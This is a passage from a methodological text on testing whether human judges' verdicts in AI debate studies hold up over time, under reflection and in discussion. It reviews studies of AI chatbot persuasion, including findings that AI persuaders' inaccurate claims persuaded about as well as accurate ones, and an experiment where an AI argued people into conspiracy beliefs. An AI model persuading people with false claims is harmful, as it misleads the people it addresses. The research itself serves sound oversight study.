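Nobody can tell for certain which group a person belongs to, since a vacillating changer may say A four times by chance. The model, called a mixture model, therefore estimates the size of each group from how common each pattern of answers is. For car-free zones, Hill and Kriesi estimated that 58% of people were opinion holders, 40% were vacillating changers and 2% were durable changers. Across all six policies, their estimates ranged from 2% to 8% for durable changers and from 39% to 58% for vacillating changers.

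On car-free zones, the vacillating changers agreed about 67% of the time and disagreed 31% of the time, so the two answers weren't equally likely. Two answers from the same vacillating changer would therefore fall on opposite sides about 42% of the time, or roughly 17% of the whole sample. That rate happens to match our invented panel, although the Swiss respondents had months between waves and were exposed to a public debate.

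The sizes of the groups depend partly on the model's strict rules. A firm supporter of car-free zones who misreads the question once can't be classified as an opinion holder, and a durable changer who makes one such mistake may also end up among the vacillating changers. Hill and Kriesi regard their results as evidence against Achen's view that unstable answers come mainly from measurement error. However, a model that allows firm supporters no mistakes is likely to classify more people as vacillating than one that allows some.

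People classed as "vacillating" may still have thought carefully. In *Beyond Black and White*, Agerberg and Christensen argue that opinions are naturally unstable when people are uncertain about what they think, and they reject stability as a test of a citizen's competence. A debate judge who sees merit in both cases could fall into the same statistical group as one who isn't paying attention.

### Several questions and the same judges

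The calculations above concern one question, but each judge in the sample protocol repeats two. With 200 judges, this gives 400 pairs of verdicts, but the pairs are clustered by judge, so they provide less information than pairs from 400 different people.

The intraclass correlation can measure this as well, by comparing reversals by the same judge on different questions. If 17% of verdicts reverse and reversals are unrelated, about 6 of the 200 judges should reverse on both questions. If 12 do, the intraclass correlation is about 0.22. With m questions per judge and an intraclass correlation of ICC, the number of pairs shrinks by a factor of

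1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

The design effect here is 1.22, so the 400 pairs provide about as much information as 328 independent ones. Ignoring this makes the margins of error too narrow and can lead to a significant McNemar's test result when there is no drift.

Pooling questions can also conceal drift. Suppose 20 judges turn against the car ban and 6 turn in favour of it, while on a proposed tram line 6 turn against and 20 turn in favour. McNemar's test detects a clear shift on each question. Pooling the two questions gives 26 reversals in each direction, so the test detects no shift.

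Clustering by question matters more if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about contested questions in general. Reversal rates can differ widely between easy and hard choices, as the kidney study showed. If 2% of judges reverse on an easy question and 18% on a hard one, and a study uses equal numbers of each, the intraclass correlation by question is about 0.07. When 200 judges all answer the same two questions, even this small correlation gives a factor of about 15 in the formula. The 400 pairs then provide only about as much evidence about other questions as 26 independent pairs would.

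A multilevel model can handle both kinds of clustering by estimating how much reversal rates vary between judges and between questions, but it needs enough questions. If the researcher spreads the same 400 pairs over 40 questions, with 10 judges each, they provide about as much information as 244 independent pairs, before allowing for clustering by judge. Using 40 questions takes more preparation than using two, but AI systems can generate the additional debates cheaply, and each judge reads no more than before.

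## Checking whether a debate's effect lasts for weeks or months

Retesting judges shows whether they keep their verdicts, but not whether the debate is the reason. To measure how much of a debate's influence remains, a researcher has to follow the judges and a control group over the same period.

### The durability ratio

Durability is the difference between the debate group and the control group at follow-up, divided by the same difference straight after the debate:

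durability = (debate − control at follow-up) / (debate − control straight after).

Suppose 200 judges read a debate about the car ban and 200 others read nothing. Straight afterwards, 60% of the debate group and 50% of the control group support the ban. A month later, the figures are 52% and 50%. The effect has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2, so durability is 20%. But if the only judges in the debate group who changed their verdicts were the 16 who stopped supporting the ban, that group's repeat agreement is 92%. It is high because the debate moved few people, and the rest had no particular reason to change.

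Durability can also be higher than repeat agreement. If 30 judges turn against the ban during the month and 30 others turn in favour of it, support stays at 60%. Durability is then 100%, but repeat agreement is only 70%.

The control group has to answer at follow-up too. If news reports raise its support from 50% to 56% while the debate group stays at 60%, the effect has fallen from 10 points to 4. Without the control group's follow-up answers, the effect would seem not to have faded.

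The ratio is unreliable when the first effect is small, because the divisor could easily be zero. Readers therefore need both differences as well as the ratio, ideally all calculated from the same people, because people who return may have reacted differently from those who drop out.

### Political persuasion after one month and ten

The available follow-ups come from conversations in which one AI system tried to persuade one person. The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had people in Britain discuss policy proposals by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and people rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after it.

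The researchers asked the participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Durability was 14% for the AI systems and 5% for the humans.

The gap between those two percentages means little because both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI systems' remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so their durability could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, even if we treat the first effect as exact. For the humans, the range is −15% to 26%. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up, which leaves more room for choices made after seeing the data.

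The large overall decline is much clearer. Right after talking to an AI system, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it. A developer who trained a system on those immediate answers would have been relying on an effect that had mostly disappeared ten months later.

Effects on behaviour faded as well. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an AI system about a children's charity gave it 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than the control group did. About four and a half months later they received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

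In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A month later, 36% of the model's effect on their views remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The conversations had initially been 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word written message. That implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which roughly 4 remained after a month.

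The two studies suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, only 1% would be left after five months, and far less after ten. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different AI systems and partly different issues. Still, a single follow-up at one month isn't enough to work out how much of the effect will remain after a year.

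### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that the drop in belief after a conversation with an AI barely faded. They asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something else. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

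The researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months, and the effect had not changed significantly at either point. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points (a seventh of the original effect) either way. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points, which is 76% of the original effect.

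These figures come from the original article, and the journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening criteria in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported that correcting these problems did not change the direction, significance or approximate size of the results.

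In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report in their summary that the effect remained after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, but the evidence that the effect lasts is weaker because only the first of the original experiments had follow-ups.

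A rating can also shift lastingly without reversing. After the conversation, 27% of the treatment group had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most people still believed the theory. If participants had given yes-or-no verdicts instead, nearly three-quarters of the treatment group would have given the same one before and after.

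It isn't clear why this effect lasted so much better than the political ones. One possibility is that GPT-4 Turbo answered the specific evidence each person relied on. Someone who learns that her main evidence is false loses a reason for her belief, which time alone won't restore, while a new argument for a policy is only one consideration among many. The car ban is probably more like the policies, although a debate about it might include a factual claim that someone relies on in the same way as the conspiracy evidence.

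New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments on 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about two recent events, the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. One group talked to a chatbot about their theory, another read a 15-item fact sheet, and a control group discussed cats and dogs with an AI. The results suggested that one conversation might make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. Debate researchers could look for a similar carry-over by asking judges at follow-up about a car ban in a different city. Memory of the original verdict would not easily explain an effect there.

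### A moral effect that seemed to grow

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that became stronger with time. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for a lower rating if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for a higher one if it was below 5. For the other four, it discussed neutral topics. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again.

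The researchers expressed each change as a proportion of the first rating. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two weeks later, the average change rose from 0.087 to 0.158 for the acts that the chatbot had argued about, and from −0.020 to 0.030 for the control acts. Although the first average nearly doubled, the difference between the two conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, a durability of about 120%. When Teng and colleagues compared the ratings themselves, they found no significant change over those two weeks.

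The control comparison also favours the chatbot. When the chatbot had argued, the scoring counted movement towards the middle of the scale as persuasion, but in the control condition it counted a rise as positive and a fall as negative. Someone who moved from 8 to 7 would therefore score 0.125 in the chatbot condition and −0.125 in the control condition. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, so this scoring makes some of that drift look like persuasion.

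A fairer comparison in the supplement uses only acts that people had first rated above 5. Over the two weeks, ratings of the control acts fell significantly and ratings of the other acts did not, so the gap between them narrowed. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that the persuasion lasted. Some of its effect may have lasted, but the narrowing gap is evidence that the effect did not grow. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was no longer detectable after two weeks.

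### Why effects fade

A debate's effect can shrink because judges forget the arguments. A judge who supported a car ban because of figures from a trial closure may remember a month later only that somebody mentioned traffic. Forgetting the figures doesn't make them weaker evidence. If forgetting explains most of the decline, the first verdicts may be better than the later ones, because judges gave them with the evidence in mind.

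Another judge may remember the arguments and still drift back to what he has always thought about cars. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in survey answers were largely temporary, which fits this explanation. Whether it counts against the debate depends on the reasons for his settled view. He might have learned something from years of driving a delivery van in the city centre that neither debater knew, or he might simply dislike being told where to park.

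When a judge drops her support after a debate, the most worrying explanation for a developer is that she has since heard the other side. If she changed her mind because a shopkeeper on the radio made a good point that the debate left out, the debate gave her an incomplete case. That conclusion still needs checking, since the interview could have been misleading.

Part of the immediate effect may not have been a change of opinion, since people who have just spent 15 minutes with a persuasive partner may give the answer that seems expected of them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this tendency can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is reasonable for the 14% of the AI effect that remained, but the tendency could still explain some of the 86% that disappeared.

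None of these studies can separate the explanations, but a debate study could begin to. At follow-up, the researcher can ask judges which arguments they remember and what they have since heard about car bans. If judges who can still state the decisive argument have moved back as far as those who can't, forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause. To test exposure, the researcher could send an article against the ban to a random half of the debate judges and a random half of the control judges during the wait. If the gap between debate and control judges shrinks more among those who received the article, opposing arguments are probably weakening the debate's effect.

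### The sleeper effect

Sometimes a message becomes more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and his colleagues described it in 1949 after showing American soldiers an army film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the film's effect was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people resist the message at first because they distrust its source, then forget the source sooner than the content.

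Suppose a debater's claim that the ban would halve air pollution moves judges 12 points in favour. Other judges read the same claim, then learn that the debater invented it, and move only 2 points. A month later, the effect in the first group has dropped to 6 points. If the effect in the second group has risen to 6, its durability is 300%, and those judges have become more persuaded by a claim they once knew was invented. Psychologists call this an absolute sleeper effect. If the second group has stayed at 2, the gap between the groups has narrowed only because the effect in the first group faded. This is much less alarming, and is called a relative sleeper effect.

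Debates could be prone to this problem because they contain many rebuttals. A judge may remember the striking pollution figure and forget that the opponent showed it was wrong. Researchers can check for this by asking judges at follow-up whether particular claims from the debate were true. The Hong Kong chatbot study is not a clear example, even if its effect did grow, because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as the neutral one and had no obvious reason to distrust it at first.

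### Good reasons or effective persuasion?

One argument for treating durability as a sign of good reasons is that over several months people talk to friends, read the news and have time to notice mistakes. An argument that depended on a passing mood or a misleading phrase should lose its force in that time. The conspiracy study fits this view, since its effect lasted and the AI had been answering people's own evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* mentions another study in which people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach.

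However, people may be wrong about what persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their conversations and found that inaccurate ones were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Inaccurate claims also made people feel just as strongly that they had learned a lot. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, prompting a later version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information made it more persuasive, but fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, against 78% with other prompts. Telling another model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so falsehood seems not to have helped persuasion, though it didn't reduce it much either.

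The way these experiments assigned positions is another problem for the good-reasons view. In the British studies, the AI had to defend a stance fixed before the conversation, whether or not the better reasons supported it. In Hong Kong, the chatbot's direction depended on the participant's first rating, so it could urge one person to condemn the manager more and another to condemn him less. If both were still following its advice two weeks later, the better reasons could not explain both changes, and at least some of the lasting effect would have come from whichever case the chatbot made.

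The findings on accuracy concern only immediate effects. Belief in false claims might fade faster than belief in true ones, in which case how long a belief lasts would be evidence of whether it is true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment that came close to testing this. An AI argued in favour of conspiracy theories that participants had been undecided about, then corrected every false claim in a second conversation. Correcting the claims was responsible, but it meant that nobody could observe how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

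Debate researchers can run a safer version with reading-comprehension questions, where a wrong answer does little harm and researchers can wait a month before correcting it. Suppose that two-thirds of the judges persuaded of the right answer still hold it at follow-up, but only a quarter of those persuaded of the wrong answer still hold theirs. If the debates persuaded equal numbers of judges of right and wrong answers, about 73% of those who kept their answer would be right. If both groups kept their answers equally often, the figure would stay at 50%, and knowing that a judge kept an answer would not help predict whether it was correct. Until someone compares how often the two groups keep their answers, a lasting effect is good evidence that judges weren't just answering politely, but weak evidence that the argument was sound.

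### When judges have heard both sides

All of these studies used one-sided conversations, which are closer to consultancy than to debate. A debate judge has already heard an opponent's objections and should be less surprised to hear them again later, which is a reason to expect debate verdicts to last longer. The opponent can also challenge false claims while the judge is still deciding, which might reduce the advantage AI systems gain from making so many claims.

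Judges leave a debate with good arguments for both answers in mind. A judge who was only narrowly persuaded may remember the losing side's best point more vividly than the point that persuaded them.

The effect of a debate is also harder to define than the effect of a persuasive conversation. A persuader pushes everyone in one direction, but a balanced debate might turn 20 judges in favour of the ban and 20 against it. The average effect would then be zero, and calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Researchers can solve this by varying which side has the stronger debater and tracking the resulting gap over time, as in the earlier example where it shrank from 20 points to 12.

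The difference between debate groups will probably be smaller than the effect of a one-sided conversation, and smaller still weeks or months later. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for initial opinions, a study needs about 44 judges per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect, and about 700 per group for a 3-point effect. A study sized only to detect the immediate effect will therefore usually be far too small to measure how much of it lasts.

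## Testing a verdict with further reading, thought and discussion

If a researcher only waits a month, whether judges come across a good argument against their verdict depends on chance. One judge might hear the shopkeeper on the radio, while another never thinks about the car ban again. A reflection probe, such as reading, structured thinking or discussion, reduces this variation by giving every judge a similar opportunity to encounter such arguments.

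### The net effect of a probe

Some of the judges who reverse their verdict after a probe would have reversed it anyway. In the earlier invented example, 200 judges answered again after rereading the transcript, and repeat agreement was 83%. Now imagine that another 200 judges, assigned at random, also read something new before answering again, and 142 of them keep their verdict. Their survival rate is 71%, so

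net effect = repeat agreement without the probe − survival rate with it = 83% − 71% = 12 percentage points.

Attributing the full 29% reversal rate to the reading would more than double its apparent effect. Even the 12-point difference between the groups is uncertain. With 200 judges in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points, and narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take more than 500 judges per group. Both groups must also answer after the same delay and reread the same transcript, or the difference will include the effects of delay and rereading.

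The net effect compares groups, so it can't identify which judges the new material influenced. The material might have led some judges to change their verdicts and kept others from changing theirs, in which case it would have affected more than 12% of the group. A probe can also have a negative net effect. If 90% of judges kept their verdict after a discussion, against 83% without one, the discussion would have made judges more likely to keep their verdicts, for good reasons or bad.

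A large net effect shows that many verdicts depended on what the judges hadn't yet read or considered. Whether their new verdicts are better depends on the quality of the probe.

### Three kinds of further reading

The most demanding test by further reading is to give each judge the best case for the side they rejected. A judge who favoured the ban, for example, reads the strongest available argument against it. The AI system that argued for the rejected side can write the text, with the same word limit for both sides. Someone should check the text's factual claims before the judge reads it.

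Judges can use source documents to check whether the debaters represented the evidence fairly. For example, a judge who reads the traffic survey can see the context of a sentence that a debater quoted. The researcher should choose the documents before the debates take place, or ask someone who hasn't seen the verdicts to choose them. Otherwise the researcher may unintentionally pick the documents most likely to confirm the verdicts. Judges may also skim a long survey, and a high survival rate would then be weak evidence that their verdicts hold up after further reading. The researcher can find out who read the survey by asking the judges a few factual questions about its contents.

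A second debate takes more of the judges' time than a single article, but it lets each side answer the other. The researcher gives the debaters the first transcript and tells them to concentrate on whatever it left unresolved, such as the position of disabled drivers. The second debate therefore builds on the first, unlike the fresh debate in the retest design.

### Are verdicts that survive a challenge more often right?

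Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims comes close to answering this, although they didn't design it to. Judges gave an answer before each consultancy, and the consultant then argued either for that answer or for the opposite one. The published results imply the following survival rates.

| Consultant's position | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | First answers that were right | Kept answers that were right |
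|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge (225 sessions) | 90% | 81% | 60% | 62% |
| Opposed the judge (223 sessions) | 49% | 25% | 63% | 77% |

When the consultant agreed with them, judges kept most of their answers, right or wrong, so keeping an answer was hardly any evidence that it was correct. When the consultant opposed them, judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and the proportion of right answers among those they kept rose from 63% to 77%. Surviving a test seems to be good evidence for a verdict only if the test challenges the verdict with some force.

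In the same challenge, consultants arguing for a falsehood also talked judges out of about half of their right answers. Only 47% of the 133 answers that judges reversed under opposition were right afterwards, and overall accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. A developer who replaced every verdict with the one given after a one-sided challenge would have made the data less accurate. It would be safer to treat the overturned verdicts as unresolved and collect more evidence on those questions.

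Judges appear less likely to abandon a right answer when an opponent can reply. Among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19, a right answer became wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, or about 13% and 36% of the sessions that began with a right answer. When these judges reversed an answer, the new one was right about 64% of the time after a debate and 40% of the time after a consultancy. This favours testing a verdict with a second debate rather than with only the best case for the losing side, at least where judges will adopt whatever verdict they end up with. However, results for judges who were sceptical of the mainstream view did not clearly differ between the two formats.

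These figures apply only loosely to debate verdicts. Judges gave their first answers before hearing any arguments in the study, and such opinions may be easier to overturn than a verdict reached after hearing both sides. Only 68 people took part, and each judged several claims, so the sessions are not independent.

### What before-and-after experiments leave untested

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 92 of the 507 participants answered the same question before and after reading one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If all 23 changes had been random slips, about 13 or 14 would have been towards the right answer, because more people started out wrong. The debate therefore probably corrected some mistakes. Among 80 people who had a consultancy instead, 16 switched to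 the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers also tested whether a correction carried over to related questions. One debate concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A judge who learned from it that supersonic airliners had really existed might then be asked whether an aircraft involved in an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4% among 89 people (confidence interval 49% to 67%), almost the same as on the debated questions. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result is inconclusive because the interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

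Both experiments used the debate to test the opinions that judges held beforehand. Apart from a short discussion in some of Carro and colleagues' sessions, neither experiment then tested the verdicts that judges reached after the debate. The researchers told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books. That was sensible for measuring what people learned from the debate, but it ruled out further reading that might have changed their minds again.

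In each study, about a quarter of the judges reversed their answer after a debate. Neither study had a group that answered twice with nothing in between, so it is unknown how many judges would have reversed their answer simply on being asked again. The gains in accuracy suggest that the debates had some net effect on individual answers, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### The order test

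A researcher can test whether a verdict depends on what the judge read first by giving every judge the same material but varying the order. In the car ban study, a random half of the judges could read the traffic counts before the survey of shopkeepers, and the other half the survey first.

In the invented results below, each order has 200 judges, and exactly half of them supported the ban after the debate.

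| | Survey first, traffic counts last | Traffic counts first, survey last |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who turned in favour | 30 | 18 |
| Judges who turned against | 14 | 26 |
| Survival rate | 78% | 78% |
| Final support for the ban | 58% | 46% |

Final support differs by 12 points depending on reading order, because judges moved towards whichever document they read last. Survival rates don't reveal this difference, so testing for an effect of order requires comparing the final verdicts.

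If the difference isn't due to chance, at least 12% of judges would have reached the opposite verdict had they read the same two documents in the other order. The share could be higher, because order may push judges in opposite directions. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 22 points, so a study of this size could easily miss a smaller effect.

Five documents can be read in 120 different orders, so with more than two or three documents, it is simpler to give each judge a random order and then compare judges by which document they read first or last. Documents that only make sense together, such as a survey and its correction, should stay in sequence.

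If reversing the reading list would have changed the city's verdict on cars, the verdict depends partly on the order of the readings. Such an order effect gives a developer a practical reason for caution, whether or not reflection has a single end point.

### Thinking alone

Thinking can change a verdict without any new material. Left to themselves, though, many judges may not do much of it, so a probe should set specific tasks, for example:

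1. Write down the reason that did most to decide your verdict.
2. Write the best objection to that reason, including any that the debaters missed.
3. State a general rule that supports your verdict, and apply it to a different case.
4. Give your verdict again, with your confidence.

Ten minutes might be enough for a first version. The comparison group should spend the same ten minutes writing about something unrelated, so that both groups are equally tired and have had the same amount of time to forget the debate.

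The third task draws on a 2015 finding by Zachary Horne and colleagues that people sometimes revise their moral beliefs when they notice that their judgment about a particular case conflicts with a principle they accept. A judge who supports the car ban because cities should reduce pollution might apply the same principle to wood-burning stoves in poor households. If she doesn't like the result, she has a reason to qualify the principle, and perhaps her verdict too.

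Joseph Paxton and colleagues tested in 2012 whether time to think helps people respond to good arguments. Participants read a story about consensual sex between adult siblings, which people tend to condemn strongly even when they struggle to explain why, and then read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among participants who had extra time to deliberate. This is encouraging because it suggests that thinking can do more than harden a first reaction. If judges in a reading probe have to answer the moment they finish an article, they may respond to a poor argument much as they would to a good one.

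Reflection does not always push moral judgments in the same direction. In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues had people solve a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong before judging moral dilemmas. This made people more inclined to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. By contrast, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against causing harm, but no more sensitive to consequences.

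The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the instructions for a thinking probe might favour one side. On the car ban, puzzles might lead judges to count up the benefits of clean air, and writing out reasons might remind them of what the city owes to people who depend on their cars. A cautious researcher would apply the logic of the order test here, giving two groups different instructions and checking whether their final support for the ban differs.

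### Philosophers who stopped to think

In the study of philosophers mentioned earlier, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether careful thought removes the influence of irrelevant details such as order, under conditions where it seemed likely to do so. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

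Each participant judged, in random order, two cases in which someone could save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing the death of one. In one case, the person diverts the boxcar onto a side track. In the other, they push someone into its path or drop someone through a trapdoor. Participants then chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. For example, one programme would save 200 of 800 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody. Saying that 600 people would die under the first programme describes the same outcome.

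The researchers told a random half of the participants, before those participants began, that they wanted considered answers. This half had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case, and were asked to spend that time thinking of arguments on both sides and imagining other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. The instructions pointed almost directly at the two biases under test, and most philosophers would have recognised the cases.

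The wait and the instructions reduced neither bias, and philosophers did no better than other academics. Being familiar with the cases or claiming expertise on them didn't help either. The effects were no smaller among people who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue before the study. This last result suggests that debate researchers can't replace an order test by asking judges whether their view is settled.

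Fifteen seconds is a short time for reflection, though participants could take longer. An hour with pen and paper might have worked better. The study therefore shows only that a brief prompt to think again isn't enough to remove order effects.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, published in 2012, suggests that the order in which people consider cases can influence their principles as well as their verdicts. People who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two boxcar cases alike. Among philosophers, the order also affected how many then endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The researchers consider the evidence on principles tentative because results were mixed for other principles and other groups. If the effect is real, a judge who completes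 the third task above may be testing her verdict against a rule she adopted because of the order in which she saw the examples. Varying the comparison cases between judges would help reveal this.

### Discussion with other judges

In a discussion, judges can learn facts that they missed and hear how the ban would affect people unlike themselves. They can also give way to the majority. The procedure should make it possible to tell these apart:

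- Each judge states a verdict and a confidence level in private before the discussion.
- Groups of three to five talk for a fixed time, with a moderator who invites everyone to speak and takes no side.
- Each judge gives a second verdict in private, with no need to agree.
- A comparison group gives both verdicts without a discussion in between.

The second verdicts within a group are not independent, because one persuasive member may influence all the others. The formula for clustered answers from the earlier section gives a design effect of 1.8 for groups of five with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, so 200 judges in such groups would provide about as much information as 111 independent judges.

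Carro and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their short discussions. Of the 127 participants, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Seven switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, a survival rate of about 90%. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether the discussion made people more or less likely to change their verdicts.

Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion, but accuracy did not improve. Confidence had been a useful signal before people talked. Across the debate and discussion experiments, verdicts given after the debate with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. Researchers using confidence as a guide should therefore record it before the discussion starts.

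In another version, 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. This is close to testing a verdict with a second debate. Nine people changed to the right answer and six to the wrong one, so the effect on accuracy was again too small to detect. Each contribution was limited to 50 words, which may have left little room for anything new.

### Information and conformity

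Verdicts can survive a discussion without being sound. When members of a group already lean the same way, they tend to lean further that way after talking, which psychologists call group polarisation. This happens partly because most of the arguments raised favour the shared view. Members may also want to appear at least as committed as the others. For example, five supporters of the car ban could hear four more arguments in favour and none against, and finish with a survival rate of 100% and an average confidence of 80, up from 65.

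Mixed groups avoid this problem but are more exposed to conformity. A lone opponent among four supporters may change her verdict because she is outnumbered. In Carro and colleagues' panels of language models, judges in the minority were much more likely to switch. Switches towards the majority don't prove conformity among people, though, because a majority has more members to think of good arguments and may be right.

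Researchers could separate the influence of other judges' votes from that of their reasons by randomly assigning judges to three groups after the debate. The first group sees only how other judges voted. The second sees only the reasons those judges wrote, with equal numbers from each side and no vote totals. The third sees neither. If 25% of the first group, 19% of the second and 17% of the third reverse their verdict, then seeing the votes raised the reversal rate by 8 percentage points and seeing the reasons raised it by 2. Most of the influence would then have come from the number of votes on each side. It would be better if the reasons had the larger effect, since judges would be responding to arguments they hadn't considered.

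Research on other kinds of group judgment gives some reason to think discussion can improve verdicts. In a review, Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and others in which one-minute discussions in small groups produced better estimates than combining the answers of people who had responded separately. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2019 that social influence made people's answers more accurate and less polarised, even on politically charged topics. Carro and colleagues also warn that groups can spread a few members' misinformation.

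Most of this research concerns questions with a correct answer. The car ban raises some questions of this kind, and a group that includes a bus driver and a shopkeeper will probably estimate the ban's effects better than any one member. It is harder to see why discussion should improve how people weigh clean air against income. If people move towards the group's average on that question, they may have come to understand other people's interests better, or they may just want to get along.

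A researcher can also combine judges' verdicts without letting the judges confer. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Of the other simple rules they tried, only weighting the votes by confidence gave a clearer gain, with accuracy reaching 65.3%. These are group decisions, so they aren't directly comparable with the individual verdicts after discussion. But independent votes take little effort to collect, and they can't be obtained once judges have talked.

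### A weekend of discussion, and the months after it

A deliberative poll takes days, whereas the probes described so far take minutes. Its organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, bring them together for moderated discussions and sessions with experts, and then repeat the survey. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up one of the largest such polls, America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 people answered much the same questions but stayed at home.

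Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of these, Republicans and Democrats started far apart, with many Republicans at one end of the scale and many Democrats at the other. After the weekend, the party averages had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. The control group's views hardly changed, so the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle can't fully explain the movement. This is the opposite of what we would expect from group polarisation. However, the discussion groups of about 13 people were politically mixed and had a moderator and balanced material to work from. Like-minded groups left to themselves might have behaved very differently.

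The researchers asked the policy questions again ten months later, in July 2020. They converted the answers on the 26 proposals to a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Policy area | Before the weekend | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

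Most of the movement had disappeared, with about 29% of the shift remaining on immigration and 13% on the economy. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group, there seemed to be no long-term effect on policy views. The overall shift was small partly because participants had moved right on the economy and left on everything else.

One year after the weekend, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers asked about voting but not about the policies. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the weekend, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about general politics and were more likely to think that their own opinions were worth listening to.

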